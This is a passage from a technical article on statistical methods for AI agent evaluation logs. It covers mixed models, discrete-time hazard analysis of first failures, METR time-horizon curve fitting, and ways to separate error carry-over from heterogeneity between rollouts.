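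Finally, the latent error doesn't account for damage that a failure itself causes. At an intercept of −4 and a latent standard deviation of 2, the correlation between neighbouring outcomes can't exceed 0.25. The agents that Rahman and colleagues studied had correlations of about 0.37 and 0.53. The latent error alone could produce these correlations only if its standard deviation were well above 2, which would mean very large swings in the agent's chance of failure. Such swings are possible, but an analyst who finds them should suspect that some failures were causing others.

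### A formula for an evaluation log

For a log with several rollouts per task, a reasonable full model is

log-odds of failure = β₀ + effect of step type + smooth curve in step number + a_task + b_rollout + u_step

where a_task and b_rollout are random intercepts and u is the autoregressive error, which starts afresh in each rollout. If every task has only one rollout, a and b are the same thing and one of them should go.

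Three packages for the statistical language R can fit it. Kristensen and McGillycuddy (2023), in *Covariance structures with glmmTMB*, document an autoregressive term with two parameters, a standard deviation and a correlation. In glmmTMB, which uses the Laplace approximation, the model is:

```
fail ~ type + ns(step, 3) + (1 | task) + (1 | rollout)
       + ar1(0 + step_f | rollout),   family = binomial
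```

Here `ns(step, 3)` is a smooth curve, and `step_f` is the step number stored as a category. The categories must be one unit apart, so ungraded steps should keep their place in the sequence. Each rollout needs a unique label, or the software will treat rollouts that share a number as one.

The March 2026 version of *Covariance Structures* adds a similar term to lme4, long a standard package for mixed models. The documentation is inconsistent about whether this autoregressive term assumes equal variance at every step by default, so it's safest to request this explicitly with `hom = TRUE`. The equivalent term in brms, which uses MCMC, is `ar(time = step, gr = rollout, p = 1, cov = TRUE)`, with `family = bernoulli()`. According to the brms documentation of *ar*, `cov = TRUE` automatically adds latent residuals for outcomes without natural residuals and allows only order-1 dependence, in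 which u depends directly only on the previous step.

Analysts should fit the model first without u and then with it, and compare the results. They should expect some fits to fail. *Review of RE covariance matrices (Σ)* shows a glmmTMB warning that an autoregressive model had not converged properly on a century of annual Nile flow measurements, even though each measurement contains more information than a zero or one. An example in the glmmTMB documentation, with six measurements per series, uses 1,000 groups to get estimates close to the true values.

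To check a Bayesian fit, Luettgau and colleagues look for few or no divergences (numerical failures during sampling), a large effective sample size, and an R-hat statistic close to 1, which indicates that separate sampling runs agree. In a maximum likelihood fit, a variance estimated at zero or a φ very close to 1 or −1 is a warning sign. lme4 can return a variance of exactly zero. glmmTMB works with the logarithm of the standard deviation, so the same problem appears as a very large negative number or a convergence warning. A zero estimate is weak evidence that there is no latent variation, because Dunsmuir and He's fits often produced one when the true variance was 1.

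A converged model can still be wrong, and the best test is to simulate new logs from it. The simulation should draw new values of a, b and u for each log, since reusing the fitted ones would make the match look better than it is. Analysts can then compare the simulated logs with the real one on features that matter for the error bar:

- the share of rollouts with no failures
- the variance of failure counts across rollouts
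- the correlation between outcomes 1, 5 and 20 steps apart
- the longest run of consecutive failures
- the failure rate near the start and end of rollouts

If the real log contains several rollouts with 40 failures each and simulated logs almost never do, the normal distribution probably fails to capture a group of stuck rollouts. If the real and simulated correlations match at a lag of one step but not at 20, the split between b and u is suspect. Analysts who compare versions of the model by their predictions should hold out whole rollouts. If they hold out scattered steps, a model can score well by filling gaps between neighbouring steps, which is weak evidence of how well it predicts a new rollout.

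The average failure rate from the model should also be close to the pooled rate in the log when rollouts have similar lengths, and its interval should be roughly as wide as the clustered one. If the model's interval is much narrower, the extra precision comes from its assumptions, and with 100 rollouts the clustered interval is safer to report.

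## The case for modelling time to the first failure

Clustered standard errors and mixed models both use every failure in the log, but for many harms only the first one matters much. If an agent deletes a customer's database at step 12, three more mistakes before step 50 change little. The operator wants to know how likely a rollout is to finish without a failure, and when the risk is highest. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study outcomes such as the time from diagnosis to death, suits these questions. A failure can also make later steps more likely to fail, which the latent error in a mixed model can't handle. Modelling the time to the first failure avoids this problem because no earlier failure can have affected the steps it covers.

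The central quantity is the hazard, the chance of a first failure at a step, given none so far. If T is the step of the first failure,

h_t = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

To get through m steps without failing, a rollout has to pass the first step, then pass the second having passed the first, and so on. The per-rollout failure rate is therefore

P(at least one failure in m steps) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_m)

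With hazards of 5%, 2% and 1%, for example, a three-step rollout fails 7.8% of the time. The formula holds even when steps are dependent, because each factor is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded.

Hazards also suit evaluations that stop at the first failure. In the earlier example with a two-state chain, stopping there cut the pooled rate from 4.0% to 1.7%. Stopping early would leave the hazards unchanged, since they don't depend on anything after the first failure.

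### Why ordinary logistic regression works

Suppose a rollout succeeds at steps 1 and 2 and fails at step 3. The chance of this record is (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)h₃. As *Mechanisms and mediation in survival analysis* points out, a joint distribution can always be written as a product of this kind, with each term conditional on the ones before. A rollout that reaches step 50 without failing contributes 50 factors of the form 1 − h_t. Let d_t be 1 if the first failure happens at step t and 0 if the rollout passes that step. The likelihood of the whole log is then

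L = product over rollouts, and over steps up to the first failure, of h_t^(d_t) × (1 − h_t)^(1 − d_t)

This is the same expression as the likelihood for independent coin tosses with chances h_t, so software written for one can fit the other. Suresh, Severn and Ghosh (2022), in *Survival prediction models*, stress that the time-to-failure model still doesn't assume independent outcomes within a subject. Demographers have long used this equivalence. Arjas and Kangas (2021), in *A discrete time method for the analysis of event histories*, give general conditions for the product form and apply it to the timing of third births in Sweden.

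Modelling the time to the first failure works because a rollout that has not yet failed has only one possible history of outcomes, all successes. After the first failure, the chance of another may depend on how many failures there have been and how recent they were. A regression on the step number alone would treat those different histories as the same.

In practice, analysts delete every row of the log after a rollout's first failure and fit a logistic regression to the rest:

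log-odds of h_t = α_t + β × write

Here α_t sets the baseline risk at step t, and β is the effect of a step that writes to a file. Williams (2018), in *Panel Data and Multilevel Models for Categorical Outcomes*, illustrates the layout with Paul Allison's study of academic promotion. Each of 301 male biochemists has one row for every year as an assistant professor, up to ten, and none after gaining tenure, for a total of 1,741 rows.

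The standard errors from this regression are valid under two conditions. First, the modelled hazard must be correct. The difference d_t − h_t then averages zero among rollouts that reach step t without failing, whatever their earlier differences were. This makes differences at separate steps uncorrelated, so the pair terms that widened the pooled rate's error bar disappear. Second, rollouts must be independent, so analysts still need to cluster standard errors by task if they ran each task several times.

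If the model has a separate α_t for every step, the hazard h_t is right as long as it equals the average risk among the rollouts still running at step t. The error bar on that average is valid even if some of those rollouts are much more fragile than others. The model is wrong if analysts impose a shape that doesn't fit, such as a constant hazard when the true one falls. If the model includes features that change during the rollout, the hazard must also be right given their earlier values. Clustering by rollout offers some protection against these mistakes, but it can't correct a misleading curve.

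In the running example, with a two-state chain, about 56 of the 100 rollouts would fail at least once, and about 3,380 of the 5,000 steps would stay in the analysis. Dividing 56 by 3,380 gives an average hazard of 1.7% per step, with a standard error of 0.22 percentage points. Over a whole rollout, this gives a 57% chance of failure, with a half-width of 9.5 points. Counting failed rollouts gives 56%, with a half-width of 9.7 points. Using the 3,380 steps adds almost no precision because precision depends mainly on the number of first failures.

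An evaluator who only wants the failure rate of 50-step rollouts can therefore count the rollouts that fail and skip the regression. The hazard model is more useful when rollouts end at different points, when risk varies with the type of action, or when the evaluator wants to know at what stage agents fail.

### Rollouts that end before they fail

A rollout that stops without a failure is right-censored, meaning that its first failure would have come later, if at all. Leaving such rollouts out would bias the estimated hazard upward. In the running example, dropping the 44 failure-free rollouts would raise it from 1.7% to 4.7%. The likelihood above includes them as having passed every step they took.

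This treatment assumes that censoring is non-informative. *Discrete-time Event History Analysis* (Steele and Washbrook, 2013) explains that individuals should not be withdrawn from the study because they are more or less likely to experience the event. A fixed limit of 50 steps meets this condition, but a safety monitor that halts suspicious rollouts does not. If the monitor catches half of all failures just before they happen, and analysts treat the halted rollouts as censored, they will estimate about half the true hazard.

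Many agent rollouts also end because the agent finishes the task. Steele and Washbrook call such alternative endings competing risks, and analysts can model each type of ending by treating the others as censoring. The resulting hazards are valid, but converting them into a per-rollout rate needs care. Suppose that at each step 1% of the remaining rollouts fail and 4% finish successfully. The product formula gives a 39% chance of failure within 50 steps, but this assumes that the agent keeps going unless it fails. Since most rollouts finish long before step 50, only about 18% fail. To get the 18% figure, analysts multiply the failure hazard at each step by the share of rollouts still running, then add up the results.

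### Two evaluations that use first failures

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, September 2026) applies this analysis to a large log. The team adapted the Stanford marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait and receive two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could wait or end the rollout by claiming the smaller reward. The team counted the first claim as the failure and treated agents that waited through all 20 steps as censored.

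The log contains 84,540 rollouts from eight models, mostly small or old ones. Of these, 14,025 (16.6%) ended in a claim, though the paper reports 17.6%, which may be an average over experimental conditions. About 6.2% of agents claimed at the first step. If that hazard had continued, 72% would have claimed by the end. Instead, the average hazard over the other 19 steps was roughly 0.6% to 0.7%, a tenth of the initial one, and a single per-step rate would hide this drop.

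The models also differed in when they failed. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had low, nearly flat hazards. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed mostly in the first few steps, and the hazards for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small peaked at the start and again near the end. A developer might respond to an early peak by changing the instructions, but a late peak suggests a problem that shorter tests would miss.

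Bogdanov and colleagues compared conditions by fitting the logistic regression described above, with a separate baseline for each step. Telling the agent to act as a child multiplied the odds of claiming by 8.65 compared with an adult persona, which would turn a hazard of 0.2% into 1.7%. Requiring the agent to question itself before deciding raised the odds by 10%. Letting agents see what their peers had done had almost no average effect. But agents that react to each other aren't independent, and the published model doesn't correct for this, so the error bars may be too narrow for the half of the design in which agents could see their peers.

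Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) were more careful about this in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, where they clustered standard errors by conversation. They asked nine models questions and followed each correct answer with up to eight challenges, such as an appeal to expert opinion. They treated the first wrong answer as the event and censored conversations at turn eight if every answer had been correct. Across 36,951 turns, an abrupt change between successive prompts sharply increased the hazard.

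Their data also show that the shape of the hazard matters. The most common survival model, Cox proportional hazards, assumes that a feature multiplies the hazard by the same factor at all times. Tests rejected this assumption for the most important measures of change between prompts. Models that instead let features stretch or shrink the time to failure had about half the prediction error, 0.18 against 0.34 on a standard score.

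More puzzlingly, conversations that had accumulated more total change seemed less likely to fail. Li and colleagues suggest that models adapt after surviving several shifts. Selection could produce the same pattern. If abrupt changes make the fragile conversations fail first, those that have survived many changes will be the sturdier ones, even if no model adapted.

### Converting per-step rates into per-rollout rates

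Readers who see a failure rate of 2% per step may want to know the chance of at least one failure in a 50-step rollout. The usual calculation, 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, gives 64%. This is correct if every step has a hazard of 2%, meaning a 2% chance of failure given no earlier failure. But a pooled failure rate is not a hazard, because it also counts failures after the first.

Suppose the steps follow a two-state chain in which half of all failures are followed by another. For 2% of all steps to fail, the chance of failure after a success must be 0.02 × 0.5/0.98, or 1.02%. A 50-step rollout then has no failures with probability 0.98 × 0.9898⁴⁹, so only about 41% of rollouts fail. If instead 2% of rollouts fail at every step and the rest never fail, the per-rollout rate is 2%. The table also includes a case in which all steps in a rollout share a failure rate drawn from a beta distribution, and gives results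 for rollouts four times as long.

| Pattern behind a 2% per-step rate | Rollouts of 50 steps that fail | Rollouts of 200 steps that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent steps | 64% | 98% |
| Two-state chain, half of failures followed by another | 41% | 87% |
| Shared rate, ICC = 0.2 | 20% | 28% |
| A few rollouts fail at every step | 2% | 2% |

Dependence does not bias the pooled per-step failure rate, but a per-rollout rate calculated from it by assuming independence can be wrong by a factor of 30, no matter how much data there is. The reverse conversion also fails. An evaluator who saw 41% of 50-step rollouts fail and assumed independence would report a per-step rate of about 1% when the true rate was 2%.

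For rollouts of the length in the log, an easy remedy is to count the rollouts that failed or combine the estimated hazards. Estimating the failure rate for longer rollouts requires a guess about hazards that nobody has observed. A constant hazard fitted to the last row of the table would correctly give a failure rate of 2% at 50 steps, but it would predict 8% at 200.

Every rollout in the shared-rate row has a constant risk of failure, yet the hazard in the log falls from 2% at step 1 to 0.6% at step 10 and 0.15% at step 50. The rollouts with the highest risk fail early and drop out, so those that remain are increasingly the low-risk ones. Steele and Washbrook describe this as a selection effect, and note that the overall hazard can fall even while every individual's hazard is rising. The same effect is central to a dispute about how AI agents fail on long tasks.

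### Ord's half-life and Hamilton's curves

METR measures each agent's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes half the time. To find it, METR plots success against task length and fits a log-logistic curve:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success declines. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve with a constant hazard of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. Success then declines exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

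Ord reasoned that a long task might consist of many subtasks, all of which the agent has to get right. Under this model, the 80% success horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's figures were 15 minutes for the 80% horizon and 59 minutes for the 50% horizon, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. If the model held, it would also suggest that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes.

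Humans didn't fit the pattern. They completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half, so a constant hazard implies a success rate of 0.4% at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives. Their actual rate was above 20%. (Ord gives the implied rate as 6.25%, because he halved it at each doubling of task length.) Ord suggested that humans might be better at correcting errors, or that the data might mix people of different ability. He gave a similar warning about agents in a footnote, where he noted that if some tasks are harder per minute than others, averaging them would make a constant hazard appear to decline.

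In early 2026, Fergus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

The scale s stretches the curve, and the hazard is proportional to t^(κ − 1). If the shape κ is 1, the hazard is constant. If κ is 0.6, the hazard ten hours into a task is 40% of the hazard after one hour. According to Zhao, Hamilton's estimates of κ were between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans.

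These fits changed Ord's mind, and in February 2026 he concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the hazard probably does fall during a task. A curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler one, but the shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model.

The estimated 99% horizon depends heavily on the choice of curve. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of 52 seconds, while a Weibull curve with a shape parameter of 0.6 gives about three seconds. Ord notes that the log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull but gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. The data contain too little information about very short and very long tasks to show which of these two curves is closer to the truth.

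### What one run per task cannot show

Ord's conclusion reads the curve as the history of a single task. But each point on it comes from different tasks, and a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can produce the same curve. The case β = 1 takes one line to prove. Let each task have its own constant hazard λ, and let λ follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. The average success rate at length t is then

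∫ e^(−λt) × h e^(−λh) dλ = h / (h + t) = 1 / (1 + t/h)

This is exactly METR's curve. Its apparent hazard is 1/(h + t), which falls as t grows, although no task in the mixture has a falling hazard.

Zhao proved in November 2026 that the problem is general. In Zhao's model, a task of length t succeeds with probability

p = exp(−Z × (t/s)^k)

where Z is the task's unobserved difficulty, which survival analysts call frailty. Z may have any distribution, provided that it doesn't depend on the task's length. The shape k describes how the hazard changes within a task: it falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Zhao shows that a log-logistic curve with slope β can come from any k that is at least β, and that a Weibull curve with shape κ can come from any k that is at least κ. A Weibull shape of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard within tasks. In one simulation,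 tasks with constant hazards but varying difficulty gave a fitted shape of 0.53.

Collecting more tasks doesn't help, since the ambiguity remains even if the curve is known perfectly. The curve only rules out values of k below β. It leaves a constant hazard possible only if the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons of 15 and 59 minutes are almost exactly at that limit. Near the limit, a constant or rising hazard would fit, but a falling one would not.

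So the evidence that persuaded Ord doesn't establish a falling hazard. It doesn't rescue the constant one either.

### How repeated runs can help

Zhao's remedy is to run each task at least twice and plot how often both runs succeed. If the runs are independent once the task is given, that happens with probability p², which doubles the exponent to 2Z × (t/s)^k. Making the task 2^(1/k) times as long would have the same effect on a single run, because (2^(1/k) × t/s)^k = 2(t/s)^k. Averaging over tasks gives

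P(two successes at length t) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

The two-success curve is therefore the one-run curve shifted left by 1/k units on a graph where each unit to the right doubles the task's length. The shift is exactly one doubling if the hazard is constant, more if it falls, and less if it rises.

If a one-run curve has a slope of 0.8, then at the length where a single run succeeds half the time, both runs succeed with probability 1/(1 + 2^(0.8/k)). This is 0.33 if k is 0.8, 0.36 if k is 1 and 0.43 if k is 2. The differences are small, so the method needs many tasks.

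Agreement between runs shows how much the tasks differ in difficulty. Both runs would succeed a quarter of the time if all tasks of this length were equally hard, and half the time if the agent could always do half of them and never the other half. The more the tasks differ, the more of the curve's gentle slope comes from mixing easy and hard tasks, and the steeper the decline within each task must be.

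METR's runs, which agree with one another unusually often, point towards a rising hazard. A clearly falling hazard would put the 95% interval for 1/k entirely above 1. Zhao analysed two releases of the data and found no such case in the main analyses. For leading agents, the interval often lay entirely below 1. This was true of nine out of ten in the newer release, including GPT-5, whose estimate was 0.46 (95% interval 0.27 to 0.76). An anonymous paper under review, which Zhao cites, independently reached a similar conclusion with a different method.

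This result is fragile. Runs launched together may share a faulty server, which would make their outcomes agree for reasons unrelated to the task and falsely suggest a rising hazard. When Zhao compared only runs from different batches, all five leading agents in the older release still had intervals below 1, but only three of the five that could be tested in the newer release did. When the newer analysis included only tasks on which humans had been timed, none of the ten agents had an interval below 1.

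### The prefix assumption

Even a precise estimate of k describes what happens within a task only if the first steps of a long task are as hard as those same steps would be as a complete task, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption. METR's data can't test this assumption because each task has only one length.

Suppose an agent completes a 24-step task 90% of the time and a 48-step version of it 60% of the time. On the long version, it might pass the first half 90% of the time and the second half two-thirds of the time, as the prefix assumption requires. Or the longer task might make it more error-prone from the start, so that it passes the first half 75% of the time and the second half 80% of the time. The success rate is 60% in both cases. Zhao proves that whenever final outcomes are compatible with the prefix assumption, no statistic calculated from them can show that the assumption is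 false.

A false assumption can cause a large error. If an agent's hazard is constant during each run but grows with the square root of the task's total length, the agent will appear to have a shape of 1.5 instead of 1.

To test the assumption, Zhao built a task with checkable steps. The model received a starting number and two lists, a and b, and had to calculate each new value by multiplying the previous one by an entry from a and adding the corresponding entry from b. The 24-step version was identical to the first half of the 48-step version. Each experiment used 100 new problems and ran each one eight times at each length. If the prefix assumption held, then for any one problem the model would be as likely to do better on the shared steps in the 24-step version as in the 48-step version.

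Zhao fixed the design and analysis of four experiments before seeing the results, but did not file the plans with an outside registry. In all four, the longer version did worse on the shared steps.

| Experiment | Model | Lengths | Drop in runs with all shared steps correct (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Replication, temperature 1 | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 points (9.8 to 18.4) |
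| Replication, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 points (8.3 to 17.6) |
| Separating the causes | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points (5.1 to 14.1) |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points (26.0 to 36.7) |

In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when those were the whole task, but only 573 of 800 did when 24 more steps followed. The 9.5-point drop was one component of a preregistered comparison, not a separate test. In the last experiment, 69 of the 800 long runs gave no readable answer and counted as failures. Even if all 69 were scored as correct on the shared steps, the drop would still be at least 22.8 points.

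The third experiment separated the effect of longer lists in the prompt from that of asking for more values. Longer lists accounted for a drop of 11.5 points, and asking for more values for only 1.3. An extra instruction in some prompts seemed to help slightly, which is why the total drop was lower. The longer lists added only 144 tokens to the prompt, but they led the model to write 1.42 times as much. The experiment can't show whether the model had trouble finding the right entry or made mistakes in its longer reasoning. For gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half of the drop, and asking for more values also had a clear effect.

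Because every step had a score, Zhao could also examine the hazard within runs of one length without the prefix assumption. If the average hazard doesn't rise, a model's chance of getting all 48 steps of a problem right should be at least the square of its chance of getting the first 24 right. In the pilot, it was about 50 percentage points below that square on average, so the hazard did rise within runs for at least some of the problems. But estimates from final outcomes exaggerated the rise. In the replication at temperature 1, they gave a shape of 5.2, compared with 3.6 from the step scores.

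These results come from testing two fairly small models on arithmetic puzzles, and agents working with tools may behave differently. A long software task could have a more confusing codebase from the first step, or it could begin like a short one. Zhao suggests that benchmark designers record whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint and create tasks of different lengths that begin the same way. Evaluations that grade every step already have the checkpoints, so they would only need the matched tasks.

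## Whether one failure causes the next or some rollouts are worse throughout

An analysis of first failures leaves out everything that happens afterwards, and in many logs the first failure starts a series of them. The first failure may have led to the later ones (carry-over), or the rollout may have been prone to failure throughout (heterogeneity). The log can look much the same in both cases. The difference matters to developers, who would fix the agent differently in each case, and to evaluators, who have to decide how long to make their rollouts.

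### What a longer rollout is worth

The table shows how many independent steps one rollout is equivalent to, based on the design effects of the shared-rate model and the two-state chain. In the last row, rollouts differ slightly in their failure rates, and a failure at one step also makes a failure at the next more likely.

| Source of the dependence | 50 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
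| Lasting differences, ICC = 0.1 | 8.5 | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| Carry-over, lag-1 autocorrelation 0.6 | 13 | 50 | 250 |
| Both, with an ICC of only 0.02 | 10.5 | 25 | 42 |

Going from 50 to 200 steps narrows the error bar by only 6% if the dependence comes from lasting differences, but halves it if it comes from carry-over. The last row shows why it is risky to rely on short pilots. At 50 steps, an ICC of 0.02 adds only about 1 to a design effect of about 4, which is easy to overlook, but with that ICC no rollout can provide more information than 50 independent steps, however long it runs.

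Carry-over doesn't always fade with distance. An agent that deletes its only copy of a dataset at step 10 may fail at every later step that needs the data, so running it for longer adds little information. Correlation can also fade without any carry-over, as it does with a latent autoregressive error. Evaluators can therefore choose a rollout length from the correlations between steps at various distances, but they need to know the cause to fix the agent or predict how it will behave after a change.

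### Heckman's urns

Economists faced the same problem with employment records. People who worked last year are more likely to work this year, and Heckman's *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981) distinguishes two reasons. Working may itself change a person's later chances of working (true state dependence, which corresponds to carry-over). People may also differ in lasting, unmeasured ways that affect their chances of working every year (spurious state dependence, which corresponds to heterogeneity).

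Heckman illustrated the possibilities with people drawing balls from urns, where a red ball means that the event happens:

- **Identical urns.** Everyone has the same mix of balls and puts each ball back. The draws are independent.
- **Different urns.** Each person has a different mix, which never changes. This is the shared-rate model.
- **Reinforced urns.** Everyone starts with the same mix, but drawing a red ball adds more red balls. This is carry-over.
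- **Drifting urns.** Everyone starts with the same mix, and after each draw a random portion of the balls is swapped for others, whatever colour came out.

With drifting urns, past draws help predict the next one, and recent draws help more than old ones, although no draw affects any other. The latent autoregressive error in a mixed model works the same way.

The data came from married women, including 198 who were aged 45 to 59 in 1968. Heckman's counts for 1968 to 1970 imply that a woman who worked in one year also worked in the next 91% of the time, compared with 10% for a woman who didn't. A model that ignored unmeasured differences between women gave recent work experience a coefficient of 1.46. When Heckman allowed for differences that persisted over time, the coefficient fell to 0.136, so the simpler model overstated the effect about tenfold.

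The unmeasured differences drifted over time, with a correlation of about 0.9 from one year to the next. Including this drift in the model nearly doubled the coefficient, which would make the overstatement about fivefold. Heckman found modest evidence of a true effect among the older women and none among women aged 30 to 44. Agents may be quite different, but a gap of 91% against 10% clearly isn't enough to establish carry-over.

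### Regression on the previous outcome

The corresponding regression for an agent log is

log-odds of failure at step t = β₀ + γ × y_(t−1) + b, with b ~ Normal(0, σ_b²)

y_(t−1) is 1 if the previous step failed and 0 if it didn't, and b is the rollout's random intercept. The coefficient γ is meant to capture carry-over, while b accounts for lasting differences between rollouts. If γ is 2, a failure multiplies the odds of failing at the next step by 7.4. As in the full mixed model, the model should also include the type of step and a curve in the step number, so that γ doesn't reflect a trend that all rollouts share.

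Leaving out b can make carry-over appear where there is none. In the shared-rate example with a failure rate of 4% and an ICC of 0.2, a step fails 23.2% of the time after a failure and 3.2% of the time after a success. In a regression without b, the estimated odds of failure would be about nine times as high after a failure as after a success, even though failures in that example have no effect on later steps.

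Leaving out γ when failures do carry over causes different errors. *Autoregressive Generalized Linear Mixed Effect Models with Crossed Random Effects* (Cho, Brown-Schmidt and Lee, 2018) treats eye-tracking data as long yes-or-no series and lets the influence of earlier responses differ between people and between test items. In a simulation, ignoring this influence could bias the estimated effects of the experimental conditions and make their standard errors too small. An evaluator who compares two prompts using step-level data could make the same mistakes.

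When carry-over is weak, a model that ignores it can still give fairly accurate confidence intervals. *On Fitting Generalized Linear Mixed Effects Models for Longitudinal Binary Data* uses simulations of 20 or 50 people, with 7 or 13 observations each, to compare a model that has only a random intercept with one that adds a Markov chain. When one positive outcome multiplied the odds of the next by 2.7, the intercept-only model's 95% intervals for a time trend contained the true value as little as 90% of the time. With the chain included, coverage stayed close to 95%. In the software rollouts that Rahman and colleagues studied, the odds of an error were about 22 times as high after a wrong step as after a correct one. Some of that factor surely comes from differences between rollouts, but carry-over could still be much stronger than in the simulations.

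The effect of a previous outcome can vary with the conditions of the trial. When biologists repeatedly press a red blood cell against another cell and record whether the two stick, earlier results affect later ones. *A Generalized Gaussian Process Model for Computer Experiments with Binary Time Series* (Sung, Hung and colleagues, 2017) models this memory effect and lets it vary with the experimental settings. Evaluators could likewise let γ differ between steps that read files and steps that write them.

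### The initial-conditions problem

The regression needs a previous outcome for every step, but the first step in a record has none. Suppose that evaluators grade only the last 20 steps of each rollout. The analysis takes the outcome of the first graded step as given and begins with the second. However, a failure at that first graded step is more likely in a bad rollout. If the regression is fitted as though b were unrelated to the first outcome, the estimate of γ will include part of b's effect. Econometricians call this the initial-conditions problem, and it matters most when records are short.

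The women in Heckman's study had decades of unrecorded or poorly recorded work history. Heckman predicted each woman's earlier experience from information such as her education, region and parents' schooling, and added the prediction to the model as another variable.

Evaluators are usually in a better position, because nothing comes before the first step of a fresh rollout. They can keep that step in the regression by setting its previous outcome to 0 and giving it its own intercept. If they leave the previous outcome blank, statistical software will usually drop the row, which needlessly brings the problem back.

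### What the order of failures can reveal

If the failure rate is constant within each rollout, the order of failures is random, and analysts can test this without fitting a model. They count how often two failures occur next to each other, then shuffle the steps within every rollout many times, recounting after each shuffle. A rollout with ten failures in 50 steps should have 1.8 adjacent pairs on average if the order is random. If all ten failures form one block, it has nine. Lasting differences between rollouts can't explain an excess over the shuffled counts, because shuffling keeps each rollout's total number of failures the same.

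A drifting failure rate would also produce an excess of adjacent failures, so finding one still doesn't prove carry-over. In the earlier example where all the latent variance came from drift, steps fail about 24% of the time after a failure and 6% after a success. The random intercept can't account for this difference because the drift happens within rollouts, so much of the difference would wrongly be included in the regression's estimate of γ.

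Analysts can add the latent autoregressive error to the regression and try to estimate both effects. If carry-over lasts only one step, the outcome two steps back adds no information once the last outcome is known, whereas under drift it does. But an agent can usually read its whole history, so a failure may influence it for much longer than one step, and the influence may appear late. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,794 coding-agent rollouts in which errors tended to start early and show symptoms late. Delayed effects like these make long-lasting carry-over very hard to distinguish from drift.

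*Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026) uses a hidden-state model rather than regression on past outcomes because unobserved factors may persist and evolve during an interaction. The choice is reasonable, but a good fit wouldn't show that failures have no effect on later steps.

The same difficulty affects a large study of real agents. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analysed runs from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models attempted 108 tool-use tasks three times each. Lee called a tool "canonical" for a task if more than half of the successful runs used it, and a call to any other tool "off-path". Across 35,045 pairs of successive calls, an off-path call made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off-path too (95% interval 20.2 to 25.2). The regression gave each run its own intercept, so lasting differences between runs can't explain the increase.

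Lee interprets this as self-reinforcing drift, in which each deviation makes another more likely. However, an agent might make several unusual calls in a row because it has reached a part of the task that needs them. An off-path call also isn't necessarily a failure. Lee acknowledges that an unobserved feature of a run could affect both how closely it follows the usual path and whether it succeeds, and proposes an experiment to test this.

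The distinction between carry-over and heterogeneity also depends on what evaluators grade. Suppose an agent makes a bad plan at step 2 that causes failures until step 50. The later failures are carry-over if the evaluators count the plan as a failure, but if they grade only tool calls, the rollout seems to have been worse from the start.

### Putting errors into the history

Experimenters can avoid the ambiguity by inserting errors at random into earlier steps. A randomly inserted error can't be a sign of a hard task or a bad rollout, so if later failures become more common, the inserted error must have caused the increase.

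In Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, the model looks up the value of each new word and adds it to a total. Models became less accurate as the conversation went on, possibly because long inputs are harder to process or because seeing their own earlier mistakes led them to make more.

To separate these explanations, the team replaced the model's earlier answers in the chat history with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history was completely correct, any drop in accuracy since the first turn had to come from the length of the conversation. Any further drop when the history contained more errors had to come from those errors, because the length was the same.

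Both effects appeared. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers increased. Length alone had less effect on larger models. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they also became less accurate as the team added errors.

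Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, which write out extended reasoning before they answer, were unaffected. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. The team suggests that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern in their context. The models also reasoned through each turn without referring back to earlier answers. Step-by-step reasoning didn't remove the effect in models without this training.

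Two attempted remedies gave further clues. Asking models to check their earlier answers had mixed results, partly because the checking filled the context and introduced new mistakes. Showing them only their most recent turns worked better. This suits a running sum, where only the last total matters, but an agent that can't see its early steps may lack information it needs.

The task is artificial, so the team also looked at annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They estimated that a similar process was involved in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These estimates are much weaker evidence than the experiment because they depend on people reading failed rollouts and judging what caused what.

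### Later injection tests

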